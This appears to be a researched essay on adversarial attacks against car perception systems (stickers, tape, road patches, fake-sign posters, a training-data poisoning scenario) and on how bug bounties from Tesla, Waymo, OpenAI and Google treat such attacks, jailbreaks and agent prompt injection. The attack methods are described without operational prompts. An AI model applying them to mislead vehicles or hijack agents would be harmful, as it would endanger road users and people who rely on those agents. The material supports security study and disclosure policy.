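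The steering attack was conventional hacking. The team altered a program on the Autopilot computer so that it sent the car their steering commands, with the counters and time stamps that the car checks. The commands came from a gamepad through a mobile device. The attackers had full control of the steering when the car was parked and at high speed under adaptive cruise control. Just after the driver shifted from reverse to drive, the attack worked only at about 8 km/h, apparently because the computer registered the car as parking itself.

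### Tesla's replies

Keen also published a web summary of the study, *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, with Tesla's response to each finding.

| Finding | Tesla's reply | Remedy Tesla pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| A picture on a television starts the wipers | "not a real-world situation that drivers would face", nor a safety or security issue | The driver can set the wipers by hand, and the automatic setting is still in beta |
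| Stickers lead the car into the oncoming lane | "not a real-world concern given that a driver can easily override Autopilot" | The driver can use the steering wheel or brakes, and should be ready to at all times |
| A gamepad steers the car | Tesla had fixed the main vulnerability before Keen reported this research, and knew of no affected customer | Security updates in 2017 and 2018 |

Tesla could name the updates that fixed the steering problem, but for the other two attacks it relied on the driver to intervene. The Register noted in *You could make Tesla's Autopilot swerve into traffic with a few stickers* (2019) that it was unclear whether Tesla had fully fixed either vision flaw.

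Tencent Keen Security Lab had used root access to study Tesla's vision system, and it reported that Tesla fixed the flaw behind that access in release 2018.24. Tesla was right to fix it, but the next outsider who wanted to study Tesla's networks in the same way would have to find another way to get access.

Tesla paid nothing for the study. It said the report "isn't eligible for an award through our bug bounty program", but acknowledged that the work had taken extraordinary time, effort and skill. InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* and FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* both carried the statement, but neither quoted a reason for the ineligibility. The likely reason is that the steering flaw was no longer new and Tesla did not count the rest as vulnerabilities. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, publicly praised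 the work.

### A rule named after a webcomic

Tesla's later reward schedule, published by Bugcrowd with a $100,000 ceiling, explicitly ruled out payment for "Confusing Autopilot by modifying the environment, such as adding lines to the road". Tesla labelled these "CWE-XKCD-1958 attacks", a joke that imitates an entry in the CWE catalogue but refers to number 1958 of the webcomic xkcd.

explain xkcd's *1958*, a fan-written guide, has a transcript of the comic, which dates from February 2018. A character worries that someone could paint fake lines on a road, or drop a cardboard pedestrian onto a motorway, to make self-driving cars crash. He then realises that this would work on human drivers too, and wonders what stops people now. Another character supposes that most people aren't murderers. The comic appeared a day after Brundage and colleagues' report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

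The joke makes a fairly good argument, since anyone who wants to cause a crash can already remove a stop sign or throw a brick from a bridge, and nobody expects a car maker to pay for a report of that. Enrique Dans, a professor at IE Business School, told FreightWaves that Keen's finding was not a bug but closer to a booby trap, and that it would be extremely hard to set a proper limit for this type of interference.

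There are also practical objections to paying for these attacks. As with other AI flaws, no single patch would fix them, and payment could invite endless variants. Tesla's schedule already excludes publicly reported issues, which would rule out exact copies of Keen's attack but not the same attack made with chalk instead of stickers. A reward might also tempt people to experiment on public roads, where they could endanger other drivers.

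These are reasons not to pay a bounty, but they don't show that the attacks are harmless. A company can sensibly exclude an attack it takes seriously. The same list excludes relay attacks, in which a thief extends the signal of the owner's key to open the car, and thieves do steal cars that way. Tesla went further when it told Keen that the stickers were not a real-world concern. That claim depends on the assumptions that altered roads would mislead people too and that a driver can step in.

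### A strip of tape on a speed-limit sign

The security company McAfee published a test in February 2020 that bears on the first assumption. Its researchers first worked out where to place stickers on a speed limit sign so that their own classifier, connected to a webcam, misread the limit. They then showed a sign with similar stickers to two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, whose cameras came from the supplier Mobileye. This transfer attack worked almost immediately. The researchers then removed stickers to see when the effect would stop. A single two-inch strip of black tape, which lengthened the middle bar of the 3, was enough to make the camera read a 35 mph limit as 85.

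The error could affect the car's speed through a feature that set cruise control to the detected limit when the driver double-tapped the lever. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) reported that both cars sped up by 50 mph. But according to McAfee, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. McAfee found that the attack seemed to work only with the first version of the feature, and described the work as "highly academic at this time".

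McAfee told Tesla about the problem on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October, more than four months before publication. Both companies were grateful, but neither had plans to fix the existing system. According to MIT Technology Review, Tesla said it would not fix the issue in that generation of hardware, and owners could not upgrade to a newer one. Mobileye replied that a person would misread the sign too and that it did not consider tricking the camera an attack. It added that it had designed the system to assist a human driver and that autonomous cars would also rely on other data, such as crowdsourced maps (Beene, 2020, *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*).

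Mobileye's first point is hard to settle from McAfee's test. Many people who saw the sign did not notice the alteration, but McAfee did not say whether they read it as 35 or 85. Even a driver who misread it would probably doubt an 85 mph limit on an ordinary street, because people use the whole scene to interpret a sign or a line. The car in McAfee's test relied on the number alone. Keen's stickers are clearer evidence that cars are easier to mislead than people, because few drivers would follow three small marks into the wrong lane. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the stickers unobtrusive and thought the underlying problem was much harder to solve than many people believe (Schneier (2019), in *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*).

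The McAfee case also weakens the argument that there is nothing to fix. A 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera did not misread the sign, though McAfee's testing was very limited. Checking the camera's reading against a map with the correct speed limit would also catch the error. Keen proposed a similar safeguard for lanes, in which the car ignores any line it has identified as leading into oncoming traffic. These checks would not make the vision model immune, but each would prevent a whole group of attacks from doing harm, much as Sprint's blocked port protected Jeeps that still had the faulty radio. A report of a perception attack could help a car maker decide which checks to build.

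### The driver who is supposed to take over

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) tested the assumption about drivers more directly. It criticised Keen's lane experiment for using a stretch of road without lane lines, where lane-centring systems are not designed to work, and for placing the stickers without a systematic search. Its attack used a printed patch that looked like a dirty road repair and left the real lane lines visible.

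The car limits how fast its steering can turn, so one misread camera frame moves it sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at 45 mph. A patch like this must therefore keep misleading the system as the car drifts and the camera's view of the road changes. To design one that would, Sato and colleagues simulated how each steering error would alter the next frame and optimised the pattern over the whole sequence.

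The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the car left its lane before a driver would normally react. On a motorway, that meant moving 0.735 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds, a common figure for average reaction time to a road hazard. They tested the patch against OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in 80 scenarios built from recordings of real drives. More than 97.5% of the attacks succeeded, in an average of 0.903 seconds or less. In a simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time. They also fed the attack's effects into a real car, which hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials even with automatic emergency braking on.

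These results do not show that the same patch would work on a Tesla. The attacker needs detailed knowledge of the target system and has to pose as a road worker to lay the patch. A driver already holding the wheel might also feel it turn and correct it in less than 2.5 seconds. Even so, it is hard to argue that a driver can "easily" override a car that can leave its lane in under a second.

Sato and colleagues also suggest an answer to Dans's worry about limits, although they were not writing about bounties. A programme could pay only for markings that ordinary drivers would ignore and that, in a test on a closed track, take the car a set distance off course within a set time. Triage would be expensive because someone would have to repeat the drive, but the rule would exclude bricks and missing stop signs.

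In 2019 Tesla answered Keen by pointing to the driver's steering wheel and brakes, but that argument has since lost much of its force because some cars no longer have a driver. Steve Povolny, who led McAfee's threat research, told Beene in 2020 that attackers were unlikely to try such tricks until truly autonomous vehicles arrived, and he hoped makers would fix the flaws by then. In January 2026 Tesla began offering rides in Austin without a safety monitor in the car, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). By December its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, was carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas, with Miami to follow on 10 December, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

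The software Keen tested is now more than eight years old, and there is no reason to assume Keen's three stickers would mislead a Cybercab. But Tesla can no longer dismiss a new attack of this kind with the reply it gave then.

### Who pays for perception attacks now

As of December 2026, no car maker or robotaxi operator seems to offer a public bounty for attacks on a car's perception. Some may pay for such attacks through private bounties or contracts that outsiders might not hear about.

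Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, takes part in the reward programme of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. As of early 2025, Google's rules covered Waymo's websites and iPhone apps, and limited the programme to technical flaws in web, mobile and browser software. On its *Cybersecurity Research* page, Waymo puts its vehicles and their driving technology out of scope, and warns riders that tampering with a car's security controls may lead to a closed account or legal action. A researcher could therefore earn a reward for finding a way to read other passengers' trip records, but not for finding a marking that sends the car into the wrong lane.

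Pwn2Own doesn't cover these attacks either. Zero Day Initiative's 2026 rules also require Tesla entries to run code, and the targets are bench-top units from a Model 3 and a Model Y, so there is no road in front of the cameras.

When Beene asked about McAfee's tape, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor then at Duke University, proposed a different approach: autonomous cars should have to pass a "vision test" of whether they can safely detect and respond to real-world situations. She said attacks like this are dangerous because "you don't have to access the system to hack it". Such a test could find weaknesses even if no outsider thought them worth reporting, but it would cover only the tricks its designers had thought of. The United States still has no federal performance standards for autonomous vehicles, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), so developers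 largely decide for themselves when their cars are safe enough. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, published the framework it used to decide in August 2026, the same week it began charging passengers in Las Vegas for rides in a vehicle with no human controls.

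## How often sign attacks work on cars people can buy

Keen's stickers misled one Tesla, and McAfee's tape misled two that used the same make of camera. Tests this small can show that an attack is possible, but not how many of the cars on sale it would work on. Academic researchers had mostly avoided that question by attacking sign-reading models on their own computers, which is much cheaper than testing cars.

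In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks by driving four recent car models past them on a road. They used two American signs, STOP and the 25 mph speed limit. They estimate that the systems they tested account for at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023.

### Two successes in thirty

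The attacks came from three earlier papers, and each adds a printed pattern to a sign so that a model no longer detects it. Car makers do not publish their models, so Wang and colleagues designed the patterns using two publicly available object detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. As in any transfer attack, they hoped the patterns would also work on the cars.

This gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and stand-in. A full grid would have had 48, so presumably some of the cars read only one of the two signs. The researchers tested each combination by driving past the sign three times at 5 mph, on sunny afternoons. Two combinations, both against the same car's STOP-sign function, worked on all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers.

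Although the average success rate was low, a pattern from a published paper hid a STOP sign from the one vulnerable car every time. Ningfei Wang, the lead author, told UC Irvine (2025), where he did the work as a doctoral student, that an attacker needs only free software, a computer with a graphics card and a colour printer.

One likely reason for the 28 failures is that the patterns were too closely fitted to the stand-in. In a later test of fake signs, SIB, one of the three methods Wang and colleagues used, scored 98.6% on the detector its designers had worked with, but between 0.5% and 20.4% on seven others. The other likely reason is that most of the cars had a memory.

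### What a car remembers

Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed it. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation. The feature is useful even without attackers, because a lorry or branch may block the camera's view of a sign that the driver still has to obey.

The car's memory of signs it has detected makes hiding a sign much harder. If the car detects a STOP sign for an instant from 30 metres away, it keeps treating the sign as present, so the attacker gains nothing by fooling the camera for the rest of the approach. The memory also makes faking a sign easier, because one mistaken detection is enough to store a sign that doesn't exist.

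A simplified example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the car looks at the sign n times as it approaches, and the attack fools it with probability p at each look, independently of the other looks. Hiding the sign requires the attack to work every time, which has probability pⁿ, while faking one requires it to work at least once, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The results for ten looks are as follows.

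| Chance of fooling the car at each look | Chance of hiding a real sign | Chance of faking a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | practically zero | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | practically certain |
| 99% | 90% | practically certain |

The table is an illustration, not a measurement of any car. Successive camera frames look alike, so an attack that fools one will often fool the next, and the real gap is smaller than the table suggests. If every frame gave the same result, there would be no gap. A car may also wait for several matching detections before it stores a sign, which would make faking a sign harder and hiding one easier. But the direction of the effect does not depend on these details. Wang and colleagues calculated their own measures of attack success for cars that remember signs, and found differences of 93.8 percentage points or more between faking and hiding. They also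 found that the usual model-level score could be off by about 50 points in predicting what the whole sign-reading system would do.

### How far to trust the 6.67%

Three runs per combination is very few, since an attack that works half the time will fail all three runs one time in eight. However, no combination worked in only one or two of its three runs. If many of the attacks had middling success rates, some would almost certainly have had mixed results, so the small number of runs matters less than it first seems.

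The low speed may matter more. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign at 5 mph and just under two seconds at 35 mph, so the slower car gets roughly seven times as many looks. Under the assumptions in the example above, an attack that succeeds on a single look 90% of the time would hide the sign on 35% of approaches with ten looks, but on only 0.06% with seventy. The test may therefore have understated how well hiding attacks work at ordinary speeds against cars that remember signs. However, motion blur at higher speeds could spoil the printed pattern.

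Wang and colleagues also knew nothing about the models inside the cars, so their 6.67% measures what someone can do with published methods and no inside access. It is a poor guide to what attackers with inside access could achieve. Keen's team was in a much better position to design an attack because it could read the scores from a Tesla's own network, and a disgruntled supplier or someone who had stolen the model would be too.

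### A ghost that reads as a STOP sign

If memory helps fake-sign attacks, a test of them on real cars should go better for the attacker. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test. Two members of the team, including Ningfei Wang, had also worked on the earlier study.

Their attack uses an image generator to make a picture that looks like street art or an advertisement but that a car would detect as a particular sign. The generator starts from a description, such as a sign with a ghost painted on it. A detector then rates how much the picture resembles the target sign, and the program adjusts the picture to raise the rating. A separate model checks that the picture still matches the description of the disguise, because otherwise the word "STOP" tends to reappear.

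The method exploits a difference in sign recognition: people rely mostly on the word, while the models seem to depend more on shape and colour. When the researchers removed the lettering from STOP signs, people recognised only 19% of the resulting images as STOP signs, but the detector still recognised 82%.

Ma and colleagues drove two production cars past their posters, ten times for each arrangement, with the poster either straight ahead or off to the side. They mainly imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign because one car could not recognize STOP signs. On the other car, they also tried a "Children Crossing" sign. An observer in the back seat watched the dashboard, and after each run they moved the car away until its memory had cleared. The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs.

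The 7% and 97% results, a year apart, can't be read as an improvement in sign attacks, because the two studies had different aims, signs and cars. Ma and colleagues also tested only two cars and two kinds of sign. Still, their result is what one would expect from cars that remember signs. At night their STOP poster fooled a detector in only 47.8% of video frames, but they argue that memorisation would make the attack completely successful on a car.

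A dashboard icon is also a fairly mild outcome, and the road test did not establish whether either car would have slowed down. The researchers tested that only in a simulator, where their fake STOP sign stopped the car in all ten runs and three older attacks never did. The simulated car detected one of the older fakes only at close range, too late to affect its driving.

The study is also relevant to Mobileye's reply to McAfee that a person would misread the altered sign too. Of the 121 people Ma and colleagues surveyed, 21% thought the disguised pictures showed the real sign, compared with 90% for genuine ones. Only 41% thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life, so the disguise is far from perfect. Still, a driver who finds a poster odd has no particular reason to report it or brake for it.

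Fixing the weakness looks difficult. Ma and colleagues tried three defences that scan the image for suspicious patches. The most effective reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but the model then detected only 4% of genuine signs, which is worse than having no sign reader. The one that interfered least with genuine signs let the model detect 97% of them, but the attack still worked 83% of the time. Another defence, which checks whether the picture's meaning matches the model's reading, caught fakes without lettering but missed those with lettering. The researchers suggest training models to give more weight to words, so that an attacker would have to use a picture that people recognise as a sign.

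### From the model to the whole vehicle

Much new work still tests only the recognition model. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for example, prints doctored signs on A4 paper, photographs them from various distances and angles, and runs the photographs through several models. This usefully tests whether an attack still works after printing, but it doesn't include a car's memory, map or brakes.

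Attacks can also be tested in a simulated drive. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) places patches in a virtual street to try to make a vehicle controlled by a complete driving program stop or steer wrongly. The test measures what the vehicle does, so the rest of the program has a chance to correct the model's mistake.

In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) attacked a different part of the system, the stereo cameras that judge distance by comparing the views from two lenses. Simple repeating patterns can make the software match the wrong parts of the two views. On one commercial camera, the ZED2, the attack made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were. In real driving, half a second of this could trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous-driving program, which leaves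 a driver or safety monitor very little time to notice that anything is wrong. In simulation, the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h. The team tested cameras and software that developers can buy or download, not a production car, so the number of cars exposed remains unknown.

### How a bounty could rank these attacks

Tesla refuses to pay for attacks that alter the road, but a programme that did pay would have to decide how serious each one was. Ranking reports by the attack's success rate on the model, which researchers already report and triage staff could check at a desk, would often put them in the wrong order. Suppose one report is of a sticker that hides a STOP sign from the model in 90% of frames, and another is of a poster that fakes one in 10%. In the ten-look example, the sticker succeeds on 35% of approaches and the poster on 65%, because the sticker has to work on every look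 and the poster on at least one.

Testing an attack on the sign-recognition model alone can overstate or understate the danger, so severity should depend on the effect on the whole vehicle, including how the car uses the reading. A false speed limit matters little if the car only displays it, more if the driver can set the cruise control to it with a tap, and most if the car adjusts its speed to match without the driver's confirmation.

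Testing this would take a reasonable amount of driving. If an attack works on five passes in a row, the tester can be about 97% confident that it works more than half the time. Showing that it works less than 10% of the time, for instance after a fix, takes 29 failures in a row. The tester would have to clear the car's memory between passes, as Ma and colleagues did, because one success could otherwise affect later passes.

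The main drawback of requiring proof on a vehicle is that few outsiders have a car and a closed road, so the programme would mostly hear from well-funded laboratories. It would make more sense for the maker to accept a promising result from a stand-in model and do the vehicle tests itself, since it has the cars and the test track and knows what its software keeps in memory. The maker would then pay to test the many attacks that don't transfer to its cars. Based on the figures from Wang and colleagues, that could be more than nine in ten, so a maker might reasonably pay the researcher only a small sum until the attack had worked on a car.

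### Naming the attack but not the car

Wang and colleagues agreed not to name the cars when they disclosed their results. Instead, they published a list of five models, with four they had tested and one decoy. Someone who owns a car on the list can tell only that it has a one-in-five chance of being the model whose STOP-sign function failed.

Ma and colleagues likewise hid the brands in their photographs, citing responsible disclosure, but promised to release their complete code and every fake sign they generated. Disclosure for ordinary software works almost the opposite way. A public advisory names the affected product, and the finder often withholds the working attack until users have had time to install a patch.

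Withholding the car's name might avoid pointing attackers to it when its maker has no fix to offer, and publishing the code lets other researchers check the results and build defences. But somebody who puts a poster beside a road doesn't need to know which passing cars it will fool. Owners who knew the name might pay less attention to the car's sign display or switch a feature off, and independent testers could see whether the maker had changed anything. At present, testers would have to test all five models on the list.

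### What the EU's advisers recommended

Some years earlier, European officials had considered how car makers should handle such weaknesses. ENISA's *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (2021) is a joint report by the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service. Its five groups of recommendations range from checking models and data throughout their working life to securing the supply chain and training staff. One group deals with incidents and newly discovered vulnerabilities, but none of the recommendations mentions bounties.

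ENISA defines an AI incident as one where the car's planning software chooses behaviour liable to cause harm, whether because of a deliberate attack or a failure in part of the machine-learning system. The attacker does not have to run any code, so stickers that lead a car into the wrong lane would count, although Tesla's bounty and Pwn2Own both exclude them.

The report recommends that companies adapt their incident plans to AI, keep records that let investigators reconstruct a decision, and share what they learn. It also calls for mandatory standards on reporting AI security incidents, and for drills that involve senior managers. The reason for the drills is that people tend to believe bad things are less likely to happen to them than to others, so discovering a vulnerability may change a company's habits more than a warning about the risk would. More tentatively, the report suggests that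 companies consider red-teaming and penetration tests designed for AI.

One of the report's technical suggestions is to compare the model's reading with an outside source, such as a map or messages from other vehicles and roadside equipment. Such a check would also have caught McAfee's altered sign. Temporary limits at roadworks are harder to check, because the sign may be right and the map out of date.

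JRC's *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022) examines official vehicle testing. UN rules already required makers to manage cybersecurity risks, but the JRC found that existing tests treated the vehicle as a black box and checked only for minimum levels of safety. It advised assessing the reliability of each component, such as sign detection, as well as the whole system. The results from Wang and colleagues support doing both, since a weak detector may be harmless if the car remembers signs, while even a fairly good one may be dangerous if the car accepts every brief detection.

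JRC staff put a sticker on a STOP sign and made a recognition system read it as the end of a speed limit. The joint report describes a similar experiment, in which altering an image changed the system's reading from "keep right" to "priority road". Neither experiment involved a moving car, so both have the same weakness as the academic work that Wang and colleagues set out to check. The JRC also warned that testing will never completely rule out accidents, and suggested designing roads with signals that machines can read reliably, so that cars need not depend on signs made for people.

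ENISA also describes how an attacker might exploit the repair process. Someone puts up signs that look like STOP signs but say "SHOP". Cars stop at them and report an anomaly to the manufacturer. An employee there sees an obvious false alarm and labels the sign as one to ignore. After enough repetitions, the correction goes out to the whole fleet in an update. The attacker then needs only a sticker to change the T on a real STOP sign into an H. ENISA considers such an attack easy to detect if the company checks these anomalies rigorously before it retrains the model, and difficult to detect afterwards.

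## What OpenAI and Google pay for, and what they exclude

Tesla does not pay for stickers that confuse Autopilot, and OpenAI similarly did not pay for jailbreaks when it opened its first bug bounty in April 2023. OpenAI runs the bounty through Bugcrowd and offered $200 to $20,000 for security flaws in its systems. A 2024 copy of the rules excluded issues that concerned only what a user typed and what the model answered. OpenAI explained that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

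A jailbreak could still earn money if it also had a security effect that OpenAI could verify directly on one of its services. Otherwise, the finder could report it through a web form with a promise of safe harbour but no payment, apart from possible awards for academic research in "very limited cases".

OpenAI also tried to prevent a kind of false alarm that ordinary software doesn't produce. A chatbot asked to behave like a computer may invent convincing output, which a bounty hunter could mistake for a break-in. ChatGPT could also run real Python code, but only in a sandbox, an isolated environment. OpenAI's rules showed what certain commands print inside the sandbox, so that hunters could check before reporting an escape.

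*OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023) reported 14 flaws within 24 hours, with an average reward of $1,287.50. By mid-June more than 4,500 researchers had signed up, but OpenAI had accepted only 50 vulnerabilities, according to The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. Casey Ellis, Bugcrowd's founder, thought the low number made sense because OpenAI exposed a fairly small set of systems to the internet. That was true of its conventional software, but the bounty didn't cover the model, which anyone who could type could attack.

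### Private bounties for biology

In July 2025 OpenAI offered its first bounty for universal jailbreaks, limited to biological and chemical risks and to people it had approved. In a comparison of seven AI developers from the same month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, found that only Anthropic had a bounty for universal jailbreaks. Google and Meta paid for other kinds of model flaw, while DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had no bounty for model flaws of any kind.

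OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set the basic task, which was to find one prompt that made ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks online, answer ten questions about biological and chemical safety. The prompt had to work from a clean chat, so entrants could not use earlier messages to make the model gradually more compliant. OpenAI presumably asked for a single prompt because someone working on a dangerous project would have many questions, and would make slower progress if each one needed a new trick.

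OpenAI changed the terms in later rounds, which it announced in *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) and a July 2026 post.

| Round | Task for one prompt | Top reward | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Answer ten questions | $25,000 | $10,000 for the first team to answer all ten with several prompts |
| GPT-5, September 2025 | Answer ten questions without setting off moderation | $25,000 | Same second prize |
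| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Answer five questions without setting off moderation | $25,000 | Only in the Codex desktop app; no second prize listed |
| Continuing programme, from July 2026 | Defeat OpenAI's "predefined biosafety challenge" | $50,000 | GPT-5.6 only, after 27 July |

In every round OpenAI could also make smaller awards for partial success.

Cutting the questions from ten to five may have made the task much easier. If a prompt has an independent 80% chance of working on each question, it has about an 11% chance of working on all ten and about a 33% chance of working on all five. But the five questions may have been harder, and GPT-5.5 may have had better safeguards.

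For the 2025 rounds, OpenAI invited biology red-teamers from a vetted list and took applications from people with experience in AI red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Applicants submitted their name, affiliation, track record and a 150-word plan. The continuing programme is still open to applications and no longer asks for a plan. Testing of GPT-5.5 ran from 28 April to 27 July 2026, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*.

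All participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the three rounds with fixed dates, the agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. As of December 2026, OpenAI does not seem to have published results from any round, including how many people took part or whether anyone won.

A working prompt should be kept secret because it could help someone get dangerous information from a model still in use, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of entrants and winners. Without those numbers, the doubled reward is hard to interpret. OpenAI may have raised it because nobody had won and it wanted people to try harder, or because somebody had won and it wanted more reports like theirs. An unclaimed prize is good evidence of strong safeguards only if enough capable people tried to win it.

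The bounty is probably a small part of OpenAI's search for jailbreaks. In its system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document that accompanies the model, OpenAI reports that it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip to find universal jailbreaks automatically. If an hour cost a dollar, the same money would pay for fourteen $50,000 rewards. OpenAI also promises to reproduce and mitigate reported jailbreaks, then retest.

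### The public Safety Bug Bounty

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI opened a public bounty for AI flaws that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities but could lead to harm. Researchers previously needed an invitation, according to heise online's *OpenAI supplements bug bounty program with data security*.

OpenAI (2026) lists agents first in the scope of its Safety Bug Bounty. A researcher can report text that hijacks another person's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak private data. The bounty also covers agents that do forbidden things at scale on OpenAI's own website, and other agent behaviour if the researcher shows it could plausibly cause material harm. The covered products include the Atlas browser and the coding agent Codex, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The bounty also covers connections made through the Model Context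 Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link an agent to email, databases or file storage.

The rest of the list mostly protects OpenAI itself. It covers model outputs that reveal proprietary information about how the model reasons, and ways to evade bans or get past controls on automated accounts. Flaws that let users reach data or functions without permission belong in the security bounty, and staff can move reports between the two programmes.

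Researchers must show the harm and give a clear set of steps that would address the issue, according to the rules quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. The rules exclude "general product improvements" from rewards and require researchers to target only their own test accounts. Brundage and colleagues suggested in 2020 that developers pay for information about flaws they could not yet fix, but OpenAI's rules mostly exclude those flaws.

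Jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI's examples are trivial, such as making the model use rude language or repeat information that anyone could find with a search engine. The private programme covers serious biological jailbreaks. Someone who finds a serious jailbreak in another field would have to hope for a private campaign on that subject or rely on a clause that lets OpenAI reward other flaws case by case. Under that clause, OpenAI asks for "actionable, discrete remediation steps", but it kept jailbreaks out of its security bounty because they lacked a discrete fix.

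### Prompt injections that work less than half the time

Under the terms OpenAI announced, a prompt injection must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page that 1,000 people ask their agents to read, and the instructions have a 5% chance of taking over each agent, the attacker can expect 50 successes, but the attack doesn't qualify. An attack that works 60% of the time meets the threshold even if it can reach only ten people, where it would be expected to succeed six times.

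The threshold also doesn't account for repeated exposure. An agent that reads the same page every day, with a 5% risk each time, has a 51% chance of being hijacked at least once in 14 days.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the 50% threshold is much too high because a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak. The point about repeated attempts is right, but the example doesn't fit, because the threshold applies to prompt injection and the public programme excludes jailbreaks whatever their success rate.

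There is a reasonable case for the threshold, mainly because it makes triage much faster. If an attack works half the time, an analyst has a 97% chance of seeing it work within five attempts. If it works 5% of the time, the analyst needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance. If resetting the browser and the test account takes five minutes per attempt, the first attack takes 25 minutes to check and the second takes nearly five hours.

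It also filters out flukes. If an agent does something strange on 1% of tasks without any attack, a hunter who tries 100 different hidden messages once each has a 63% chance of seeing at least one false success. An unreliable attack may also be easier to catch in use, since 950 failed attempts give OpenAI and its users many chances to notice something odd.

But OpenAI could get most of these benefits by asking the finder to repeat the attack. Ten successes in 200 automated runs would be strong evidence of a real attack, because an agent that misbehaved by chance 1% of the time would do so ten or more times in fewer than one in 20,000 sets of 200 runs. OpenAI could then check the finder's log against its own records of the finder's test accounts, which would take less time than repeating all 200 runs.

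OpenAI's programme page, as quoted in the Forum post, already accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" with a high impact if the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke. This is a better rule than the flat 50% in the announcement, but a researcher who has read only the announcement might never submit such a report. It is unclear which rule OpenAI's triage staff follow when the two conflict. They could rank such reports by multiplying together the success rate, the number of people an attacker could reach and the harm to each person. The number of people would be a rough guess, but the 50% rule leaves it out.

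### Google looks for another victim

Google (2023) published its first detailed criteria for AI reports in October 2023, six months after OpenAI opened its security bounty.

| Type of attack | Google accepted | Google rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks | Hidden instructions that change a victim's account or assets, or affect decisions about the victim | Jailbreaks and false statements in the user's own session |
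| Extracting training data | Recovery of sensitive, non-public information | Recovery of public or harmless information |
| Manipulating a model or its training data | Cases where the output changes a victim's account or data | Cases without that effect |
| Adversarial examples | Inputs that reliably fool a security control | Errors with no feasible path to harm |
| Model theft | The exact design or weights of a confidential model | Approximate copies, or models that are not confidential |

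Most of these rules depend on whether the attack affects someone else. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot in their own session gets only the text they asked for, so there is no victim under Google's test. The test works well for rude text but less well for dangerous instructions, which may put people at risk who have never used the product. Google also excluded harmful uses that were already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer that is available online.

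Google accepted some adversarial examples, the category that includes the sticker attacks Tesla refuses to pay bounties for. Someone who altered a malicious file so that an AI filter let it through might have qualified. The criteria required that an attacker be able to trigger such a failure "reliably" but set no minimum success rate.

At the time, Google handled these reports in a programme for abuse risks, which arise when people can misuse a product's features. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* explain that such a feature often needs protection against misuse at scale, and that Google shouldn't necessarily disable it. A report can therefore earn a reward even if there is no single fault to repair. This answers part of OpenAI's original objection to paying for model issues, although Google still excluded jailbreaks.

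Google announced a separate reward programme for AI on 6 October 2025, according to SQ Magazine. Payment depends on what the attack does and how important the product is. An attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product and $15,000 in a standard one, as Kovacs reported. Leaks of sensitive data earn up to $15,000 in either, and up to $10,000 in less important products. Bonuses can raise the maximum to $30,000, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*.

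Google pays up to $5,000 for a report of model theft, which looks very low for a confidential model that may have cost a lot to train. But its reward panel pays the highest amount available under either its abuse or its security rules, so a researcher who showed that a model could be stolen through an ordinary software flaw might earn more.

The current programme also covers attacks that cross from one account to another, such as a calendar invitation that makes the recipient's AI system do something the recipient never asked for. It still does not pay for jailbreaks or hallucinations.

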